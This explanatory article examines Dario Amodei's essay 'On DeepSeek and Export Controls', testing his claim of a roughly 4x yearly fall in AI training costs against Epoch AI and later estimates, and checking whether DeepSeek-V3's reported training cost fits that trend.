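# Dario Amodei's cost-curve argument in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

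## The essay and the argument it makes

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* is an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Published on 29 January 2025, it disputes what many investors and commentators were concluding that week from a cheap and capable Chinese language model. They thought it showed that advanced chips mattered less than they had supposed, and that the US rules restricting the sale of such chips to China (the export controls) had failed or lost their point. Amodei wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability had been falling roughly fourfold a year, and that the Chinese model was about as cheap as that trend implied. Because companies had always spent such savings on better models, he argued, a country's supply of chips would continue to determine how good its models were.

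### Two models and a stock-market fall

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released two models. On 26 December 2024 it announced DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model that anyone could download (DeepSeek, 2024). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers (DeepSeek, 2025). The company said R1 was on a par with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

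The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Specialists noticed the figure at once. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Meta had used about 11 times as many chip-hours to train what looked to Karpathy like the weaker model.

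The wider public took notice only after R1, and by then the story had grown into a claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions. Fortune (2025) attached the $6 million to R1, although DeepSeek had reported it for V3, and called it "peanuts" compared with the billions flowing into Silicon Valley. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train on, fell almost 17%. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, reported that the fall wiped out nearly $600 billion of market value. According to Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, this was the largest one-day loss by any company in US history.

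The popular comparison was between the cost of chip time for one DeepSeek training run and the entire budgets of American companies. Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared with V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek had still spent much less, but nowhere near several hundred times less.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day as Amodei's essay, took the opposite view. It argued that the controls may even be speeding up China's progress, because Chinese engineers short of chips learn to use them more efficiently.

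### Scaling curves and compute multipliers

Amodei built his reply on three "dynamics" of AI development, and the first two require some vocabulary. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and the training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in this process. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, multiplied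 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion to get about 3 × 10^24 operations. Dividing training compute by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the hourly price of a chip gives the cost in dollars.

The scaling curve relates what a company spends on training to how capable the resulting model is. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document its regularity, when they worked at OpenAI. He illustrated the curve with hypothetical numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. Amodei suggested that a tenfold increase may be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and that of someone with a PhD.

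His second dynamic is that the curve itself moves. Researchers keep finding changes to a model's architecture, or ways to run it more efficiently on its chips, that give the same capability for less money. Amodei calls the size of this saving a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% model costs $50 million instead of $100 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. If the improvements do not overlap, their multipliers multiply, so two 2x improvements make 4x, as do roughly eight 1.2x improvements. The table extends Amodei's illustration to a full year at his 4x rate.

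| Coding tasks solved | Original cost | After one 2x multiplier | After a year at 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| 40% | $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| 60% | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

Amodei moves between two yearly rates without clearly distinguishing them. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, due to better methods and, in most estimates, better data. Cost decline is the yearly fall in the dollars needed, which also includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Amodei started from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year for algorithmic progress, noted that it left out hardware and that progress had probably sped up since, and guessed that "the number today is maybe ~4x/year". His 4x therefore reads most naturally as a cost decline.

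Researchers often give such rates as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. A halving time of h months equals a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, so a halving time of 6 months equals 2^2, or 4x a year. The older estimate of 1.68x a year corresponds to a halving time of about 16 months. The gap between the two rates widens quickly because they compound. Over three years, 1.68x a year comes to a factor of nearly 5, and 4x a year to a factor of 64.

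Amodei claims that when the curve moves, companies choose a better model over a cheaper one practically every time, and raise the budget as well, because greater capability is worth so much to them. He thinks newcomers get this wrong because they expect AI to behave like a product of fixed quality that gets cheaper, so that its makers end up needing fewer chips. In the illustration, a company spent $100 million on a model that solves 60% of the tasks. A year later, after a 4x shift, it could have the same model for $25 million, or it could spend $100 million again and, going by the same curve, reach about 72%.

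### A new kind of training

The third dynamic is a change in what companies scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining. In 2024 several began to put serious effort into a further stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning. In this stage, the model writes out several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers. Training rewards the attempts that end in the right answer, which makes similar attempts more likely.

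DeepSeek's engineers showed how much this can add. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took the pretrained V3 and gave it this treatment alone, with no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (They called this version R1-Zero. The R1 that the public used went through some further rounds of training, mainly to make it readable and more generally useful.)

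Amodei guessed correctly that the step from V3 to R1 had been "very cheap". Epoch AI estimated its cost at about $1 million, based on details DeepSeek had disclosed. DeepSeek's own figure, published in September 2025, was $294,000, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. That is about a twentieth of the cost of the V3 run. Both figures cover chip time for the training itself, but not salaries or experiments.

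Because reinforcement learning was still so cheap, Amodei thought R1 was weak evidence about which company would lead. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curve, and in January 2025 every company was near the bottom of it. Going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, he wrote. That tenfold step costs only $0.9 million, so any company that already had a strong pretrained model could afford it, and several could produce similar reasoning models at about the same time. A later tenfold step, from $100 million to $1 billion, costs $900 million and requires correspondingly more chips. Amodei called the moment a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies moved up the curve. He regarded V3 as the real innovation and R1 as essentially a repeat of what OpenAI had done with o1. He suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it showed users its chain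 of reasoning, which o1 kept hidden.

### The argument as numbered premises

Amodei did not lay his case out as a formal argument, but it comes apart cleanly enough into six steps.

1. The cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 4x a year.
2. DeepSeek-V3 comes close to US models 7 to 10 months older, at roughly the cost that this rate predicts.
3. So V3 is a point on an existing trend and no discontinuity.
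4. Companies spend what they save on better models, and their total spending keeps rising.
5. So the number of chips that a country's companies can get still decides who leads.
6. So export controls on chips matter more than they did before DeepSeek's releases.

The yearly rate (1) and the comparison of V3 with older US models (2) are empirical claims that anyone with the right records could check. The claim that V3 is no discontinuity (3) follows from them by arithmetic, so it is as certain as they are. The claim about spending (4) is partly empirical, since companies' past budgets are a matter of record, and partly a forecast that companies will keep reinvesting their savings.

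The rest of the argument is mostly forecast. The claim about chips (5) depends on Amodei's expectation that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also expected China's own chips to stay uncompetitive for that long. The conclusion about export controls (6) further assumes that governments can enforce the controls well enough to keep millions of chips out of China. It also assumes that an American lead would be better than parity, which is a political judgement.

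Amodei answers the panic of late January by showing that V3 was on trend, but his policy conclusion depends mostly on the claim that companies reinvest their savings. Suppose V3 had broken from the trend and cost a twentieth of what the trend predicted. DeepSeek had published its methods, and Amodei expected American and Chinese companies alike to adopt whatever was new in them. If both sides then put the savings into larger efforts, the side with more chips would still have the advantage. A break from the trend would weaken the case for controls only if DeepSeek could keep the method to itself, or if companies stopped finding extra capability worth paying for.

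The conclusion also goes slightly further than the argument supports. Steps 1 to 5 would justify saying that the controls matter as much as before, but Amodei says they matter "more". He gave the missing reason a week later in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. Previously, he said, three to five American companies had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could as well. Whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. On this view, DeepSeek had shown that China had the engineers, so chips were what the United States could still withhold.

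### Amodei's own position

Amodei had a stake in the question, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and gains if a rival is short of chips. He had also reached his conclusion before the events he was commenting on. On 6 January, three weeks before Nvidia's fall, he and Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, called for strong export controls in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Amodei mentioned at the start of his essay that he had recently made this case, and he has not softened since. A year later he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, in the Bloomberg interview *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

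Amodei also knew from his job what it cost to train a frontier model, which few of his readers did. He declined to give the exact number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers must trust his rough figure of "a few $10M's" for the American side of the comparison in step 2. He was generous to DeepSeek, taking its $6 million figure at face value and setting aside reports that it had used distillation, that is, trained its model on the outputs of a stronger American one. If either assumption was wrong, V3 was a smaller achievement than he allowed, and his claim that it broke no trend would be easier to defend. Outsiders can, however, estimate the 4x rate from published models without Anthropic's help.

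## The figure of 4x per year and Epoch's estimates

The only measured number in Amodei's passage on yearly rates is 1.68x, and it comes from image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who were on his team at OpenAI, found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less training compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, which is equivalent to a 1.68x improvement per year. They found faster falls for some language and game-playing systems, but over much shorter periods.

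Amodei offers no data for the increase from 1.68x to 4x, only a link to another estimate. He also doesn't make clear whether the 4x includes hardware improvements. A few sentences earlier, he counts new generations of hardware among what shifts the curve, which supports reading 4x as the total cost decline. But the 1.68x covered algorithms alone, and "the number today" could mean an update of that figure. In that case, cheaper hardware would reduce costs further, and the total decline would be above 5x.

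SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, attributed a figure of 10x to Amodei. The tenfold fall in his essay is in the price of using a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark and cost developers about a tenth as much per token. This works out to a fall of 10^(12/15), or about 6.3x, a year. Price also depends on the seller's profit margin and how efficiently the trained model runs, so it only roughly indicates training costs.

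### Epoch AI's measurement

For language models, the main estimate available in January 2025 came from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared each model's size, training data and release date with its loss. Loss (also called log-perplexity) measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

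They started from a standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To account for progress over time, Ho and colleagues multiplied N by e^(pt) and D by e^(qt), where t is the number of years since a reference date, so a recent model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more text. They found p and q by fitting the formula to the data. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(p+q) a year. Their central estimate was that the compute needed halves every 8 months, which makes p + q about 1.04 and the yearly rate 2.8x. Most writers round this to 3x.

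Newer models are nearly always bigger too, which weakens the estimate because the fit has to separate the effects of algorithmic progress and size. The original 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months (5.3x to 1.8x a year). When Ho later recalculated it with updated data, it widened to 2 to 22 months (64x to 1.5x), though the central estimate didn't change. Amodei's 4x is well within the wider interval, but that interval is broad enough to include most other plausible figures.

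The 3x excludes hardware improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), cites another Epoch AI figure, that the number of operations a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. Multiplying the two gives 3 × 1.3 = 3.9x, and a more optimistic 40% for hardware gives 4.2x. So if Amodei meant a cost decline, his guess is very close to what Epoch's central estimate implies. This is an inference, since Amodei showed no such calculation and may have had Anthropic's own records in mind.

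The 3x also excludes post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Counting it would make the rate even higher, as Epoch AI noted in early 2025 in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less*.

### Later estimates

Most of the later estimates are higher. Ho collected them in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), for Epoch AI's newsletter. Some researchers fit a statistical model, as he did in 2024. Others pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure the slope of a line through those models. The second method requires fewer assumptions, but each line runs through only a handful of models. Ho shows how this can go wrong with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth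 of the training compute. Treated as a trend, that would be a 5x reduction in compute every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew such lines in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on an index of benchmarks, and estimated that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by 16x to 60x a year. This catch-up progress is likely to outpace efficiency gains at the frontier, because a follower can copy what the leader published, aim at benchmarks the leader has already passed, or use distillation. Ho points out that distillation makes an old capability cheaper without letting the leader reach a new one.

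Scher's data lack many proprietary models because their developers do not disclose training compute. The first recorded model at a given capability level may therefore be unusually inefficient, such as one of the Grok models, which would make the later fall in compute look too steep. A commenter on the version of Scher's post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers write, considered this the main problem with the missing data and otherwise expected the omissions to bias the estimate downwards. Capability levels without the suspect models still gave about 16x to 26x, which the same commenter found reasonable or perhaps slightly high.

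Two other groups estimated lower rates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model to estimate 3x per year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Price of Progress*, also estimated 3x, but for the cost of running openly available models of a given quality, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Ho and colleagues published a second study in 2025, and its results depended heavily on the method.

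| Estimate | What falls | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Compute for a given pretraining loss | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Compute for a given capability, mostly pretraining | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| Same study, direct observation | Same | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Same study, simpler regression | Same | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Compute for a given capability, mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x |
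| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | Compute to catch up with an existing capability | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of running a model of given quality | 3x | not given |
| Ho, 2026, best guess | All training compute, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges for Scher and for Ho's best guess are 80% intervals. Scher's range goes with an overall guess of 20x. Ho added that his number might change with the day and what he ate for breakfast.

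He also wrote that the evidence for progress of several times a year "corroborates Dario Amodei". That is true, but it adds little support for 4x in particular. Amodei's number was a guess, and Ho's best guess is two and a half times higher, before counting hardware. One of Ho's comparisons is closer to 4x. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had several years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses the MMLU scores of OpenAI's models to estimate a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

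He has more serious doubts about his own method than the breakfast remark suggests. His 2025 model assumed that all companies have equally good methods and data at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill calculated that without this assumption, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower or substantially faster.

### Whether the gains add up

At 4x a year, seven years of progress come to about 16,000x, which Byrnes thinks is "nuts". He chose seven years because Amodei had been working on Transformer-based language models for at least that long. Byrnes counts the Transformer, a design from 2017, as a big advance, along with one later correction to how developers balanced model size against training data. He roughly estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. The largest is mixture of experts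 (using only part of the model on each token), which he puts at 2x or 3x.

He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose Anthropic's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed during training. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone inside the company might record a 1.5x compute multiplier, although each useful operation costs the same as it did before the expansion. Or suppose a new chip can calculate with less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training method to use them, saving a factor of 1.3. An insider may credit this saving to the software while an outsider credits it to the chip, and multiplying their estimates together would count it twice.

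If the 4x is a cost decline, the new chip is a valid example, because it lowers costs whatever the source of the savings. Counting the return of chip utilization to 60% is a mistake on either reading, and such gains probably haven't saved much anyway. One commenter listed published utilization figures for large training runs: 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers have mostly been keeping utilization from falling as clusters grew.

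The better reply to Byrnes is that Amodei gave 4x as the figure for "today" and said that progress had sped up. Byrnes partly conceded the point but still read the essay as implying an improvement of at least 3,000x over seven years. He would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, when the easy improvements had not yet been found. A commenter replied that far more people are now looking for improvements.

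A rough calculation can start with yearly gains of 1.68x from algorithms and 1.3x from hardware for 2018 to 2020, or about 2.2x combined. If the combined rate then climbs steadily to 4x by 2025, the seven-year total is about 1,100x. Hardware accounts for about 6x of this and everything else for about 170x, far less than 16,000x.

Byrnes's own sanity check gives a similar figure. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy could match it with nanochat, a small open model that costs $73 to train. The cost fell by a factor of about 600, or 2.5x a year. Byrnes splits this into roughly 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering optimisations and 8x from better data. Because this comparison is in dollars, it is closer to a direct measurement of cost decline than anything in the table. It suggests that 4x a year is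 too high as a seven-year average, at least for very small models, but it doesn't rule out 4x for 2024. Byrnes wrote that he has no experience of training language models and felt odd lecturing Amodei on the subject.

### Scale and data

Gundlach and colleagues raise a different criticism, about what the measured rates mean, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained old and new kinds of model side by side and found that the new kind's advantage grows with the size of the training run. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design it replaced, at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, near the largest runs in their data, the advantage exceeds 20,000x, equivalent to 2.23x a year. Nearly all of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between model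 size and data.

Byrnes imagines that the industry adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then makes no further discoveries, but keeps building larger models. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, Epoch's method would count a further tenfold of algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. One commenter doubted this because Epoch's data include many models of different dates and sizes, so the fit should in principle separate the effect of date from that of size. The commenter conceded, however, that date and size are strongly correlated.

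The experiments behind the 2.23x figure used at most 10^18 operations, so the figure depends on extending the trend lines by five orders of magnitude. They also cover only innovations up to 2023, which excludes reasoning models and most of what DeepSeek added. Even so, Ho accepts the main point against his own earlier work. Gains of this kind save substantial money for a company that trains at large scale, so they belong in Amodei's cost curve. But they depend partly on growing budgets, and a company that kept training at the same scale would see smaller gains.

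The size of this overstatement in a company's own figures depends on how often the company measures progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model. In his made-up example, last year's best model took 10^25 operations and this year's took 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match this year's model, so the gain is about 3.3x. Testing both sets of methods at last year's scale instead gives 2.5x. The overstatement is modest here because compute grows only threefold between the two measurements. If Amodei took his 4x from internal comparisons like this, correcting for scale dependence would not lower it much.

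Better data may explain much of what remains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0x over the period, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44x, or 1.9x a year. This rate is again well below 4x a year, but it covers only pretraining, with public methods and at most 10^19 operations. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

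Byrnes doubts that improvements in data can account for Amodei's figure, because the passage on compute multipliers mentions architecture and hardware but not data. That is a fair reading of the text, but it does not affect the cost argument. A company that reaches the same capability for a quarter of the money saves the same amount whether it changed its architecture or its training data.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

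In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should track the loss of their models after pretraining. He also released loss figures, which AI companies rarely share, for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models less than 0.8, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

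Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham reported that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, and finds a less clear speed-up in the loss curve Anthropic published in December.

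None of this yields a new value for Amodei's rate, because METR plotted loss against release date, which does not separate the effects of algorithms and compute. A steeper line could mean better methods, larger training runs or both. A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is also not a sevenfold change in efficiency, because under the scaling law each further cut of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

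One explanation of the break doesn't require a lasting acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) recalled that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described its model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements together with compute it had not been using for pretraining. The timing fits, and a backlog at one company would also explain why Anthropic's curve bends less.

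Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This flat stretch before 2026 does not imply that the cost of reaching a given loss stayed the same. A company that reaches the old loss with a quarter of the compute has made the saving Amodei described but has not put it back into pretraining. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A yearly rate for capability would have to include what reinforcement learning added, which both Epoch's 3x and OpenAI's curve leave out.

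## Whether DeepSeek-V3 fits the trend

Amodei used his 4x rate for one comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and the leading American models trained about a year before his essay. DeepSeek described its $5.576 million training run in enough detail for outsiders to check whether the reported chip-hours are plausible.

Epoch AI checked DeepSeek's reported training hours in January 2025. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips and about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 55 days. Dividing V3's 3 × 10^24 operations by those hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, which is 23% of an H800's theoretical speed. Meta reached 38% to 43% with Llama 3.1. If DeepSeek had reported far fewer hours than it used, its chips would appear implausibly fast, but they appear rather slow. Epoch found no evidence of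 underreporting and thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

The check relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of training tokens. Anyone can count V3's parameters because the model is public, but outsiders can't verify how much text it was trained on, as Amodei pointed out in a footnote. Epoch considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this scale.

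### How DeepSeek kept the cost down

The biggest saving comes from mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and one more that processes every token. For each token, the model selects 8 of the 256. If V3 used all of its 671 billion parameters on every token instead of 37 billion, it would need about 18 times as many operations. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would also be more capable.

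The drawback is that the experts are on different chips, which must keep exchanging data. Epoch calculated that sending every token to its experts could take more than 11 days of the 55-day run, and that is only one of several such transfers. Without countermeasures, communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped the transfers with calculation and tuned the model so that experts on nearby chips tended to work on the same tokens. The chips were still idle much of the time, which helps explain the 23%.

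DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second, but risks rounding errors that spoil the training.

Multi-head latent attention, the third technique, has less to do with training costs. A language model stores data about the tokens it has already read so that it doesn't have to process them again for each new one. DeepSeek's method compresses this data, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. The method may also have reduced training costs indirectly, since DeepSeek's own experiments showed that models using it performed better than models using the common alternatives. Epoch was unsure how far to trust those experiments. DeepSeek introduced the method in mid-2024 with V2, V3's predecessor.

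### The on-trend calculation

Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei's essay. If costs fall 4x a year, the cost of training a model of the same quality would have fallen by between 2.8x (4^(9/12)) and 4x in that time. Amodei also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet "by ~2x on the scaling curve", meaning that, with the same methods, a model as good as V3 would cost half as much to train as one as good as Sonnet. This doubles the expected saving to between 5.7x and 8x. Amodei took the top of the range and wrote that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8x less.

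Multiplying V3's $5.576 million by 5.7 and by 8 gives $32 million and $45 million. V3 is on trend if Sonnet cost an amount in that range, ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more, and behind it if Sonnet cost less. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", but he added that V3 was on trend "at best and probably not even that", which suggests that Sonnet cost less than $45 million.

Amodei's dates slightly favor his argument. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, so the gap between the two training runs was about 7 to 10 months, the figure he gives elsewhere in the essay. The table shows the calculation with both gaps, and with Epoch's 8-month halving time instead of 4x a year.

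| Rate and gap | Expected saving at equal quality | Sonnet cost that puts V3 on trend, no allowance | Same, with the 2x allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year, 9 to 12 months | 2.8x to 4x | $16 million to $22 million | $32 million to $45 million |
| 4x a year, 7 to 10 months | 2.2x to 3.2x | $13 million to $18 million | $25 million to $35 million |
| 8-month halving time, 9 to 12 months | 2.2x to 2.8x | $12 million to $16 million | $24 million to $32 million |

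Epoch's halving time applies only to training compute. It is the fairer measure if Anthropic and DeepSeek paid about the same for each operation, but Amodei doesn't say which chips Anthropic used or what they cost.

The allowance affects the result more than the choice of rate does. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure assumed here and not given by Anthropic, V3 cost 5.4 times less. Over 10.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, that implies a cost decline of 3.1x a year with the allowance and 6.8x without it. Over 8.5 months, the middle of the shorter range, the annual declines are 4.0x with it and 10.8x without it.

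Without the allowance, V3 looks better than the trend, but not by much. At 4x a year, costs fall 3.4x in 10.5 months, so a saving of 5.4x beats the trend by a factor of 1.6. With the shorter gap, the factor is 2. Amodei wrote that every frontier company sometimes finds a compute multiplier of about 2x, so even without the allowance, DeepSeek is ahead of the trend by roughly one such multiplier. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 would beat the trend by a factor of 2.7 over 10.5 months, which would be harder to explain.

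### Unpublished evidence

The allowance and Sonnet's cost both come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check either. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, made this objection in a post that a podcast later read out as *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, complaining that Amodei relied mostly on internal, unpublished evaluations. Amodei had described V3 as close to the best models and stronger on some narrow tasks, and Wolf doubted that this supported a general verdict of 2x worse. He was also unconvinced by a comparison between DeepSeek's published costs and Anthropic's vague ones.

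Wolf is right that this is weak evidence for a number that can move the implied rate from 3.1x to 6.8x. But his own experience partly supports Amodei's view that Sonnet was the better model. He added in a postscript that Claude was his default model for complex coding, and real-world coding was Amodei's main example of something Sonnet still did much better.

Outside estimates of Sonnet's training cost are too imprecise to show whether V3 fits the trend. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, inferred from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The same page also gives a likely range of 1 to 4 × 10^25. On Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, that much training would cost about $14 million to $56 million. V3 would be behind the trend at the low end of that range, even without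 the allowance, and ahead of it at the high end, even with the allowance.

Epoch also compared V3 with the leading US companies' models and guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind those companies in the efficiency of its methods. If so, one of them could have trained a model like V3 for the same money in mid-2024, and V3 did not break from the trend. This is the best available answer to Wolf because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's private evaluations. But Epoch called it a best guess, published no calculation, and had no access to the US companies' training records either.

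### Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 as baselines

Readers who distrust Anthropic's figures can compare V3 with a model whose training compute is public. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. Its model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours, which confirms the 11x gap Karpathy noticed. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes V3 as a substantial improvement on the Llama model, so the gap at equal quality is larger than 11x. At Amodei's rate of 4x a year, costs would fall only 1.8x in five months. An 11x reduction in that time would be more than 300x a year if it continued.

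Nearly all of this gap comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports training on 15.6 trillion tokens, only about 5% more than DeepSeek used. Meta knew about mixture of experts, a technique from 2017, but chose a dense model to keep the training run stable. It also chose relatively simple post-training methods.

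Llama was expensive for its quality, even by the standards of its time. At $2 per GPU-hour, its training would have cost about $62 million, twice the $30 million assumed for Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. Yet the two models performed about equally well in the Llama team's own comparison. Llama led on 8 of 15 tests, half of them by less than a point, and Sonnet led on 6, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 59.4% against Llama's 51.1%. DeepSeek had also been more efficient than Meta for some time. Epoch's benchmark method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's training compute by a factor of 4.6, which means that V2 already performed like a typical model with several times its compute.

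The Llama comparison shows a jump, but mainly in what openly published methods could achieve. Someone who knew only the public record in December 2024 had good reason to be surprised by V3. But Amodei's trend concerns what the best companies could do, including those that publish little, and Llama is a poor guide to that.

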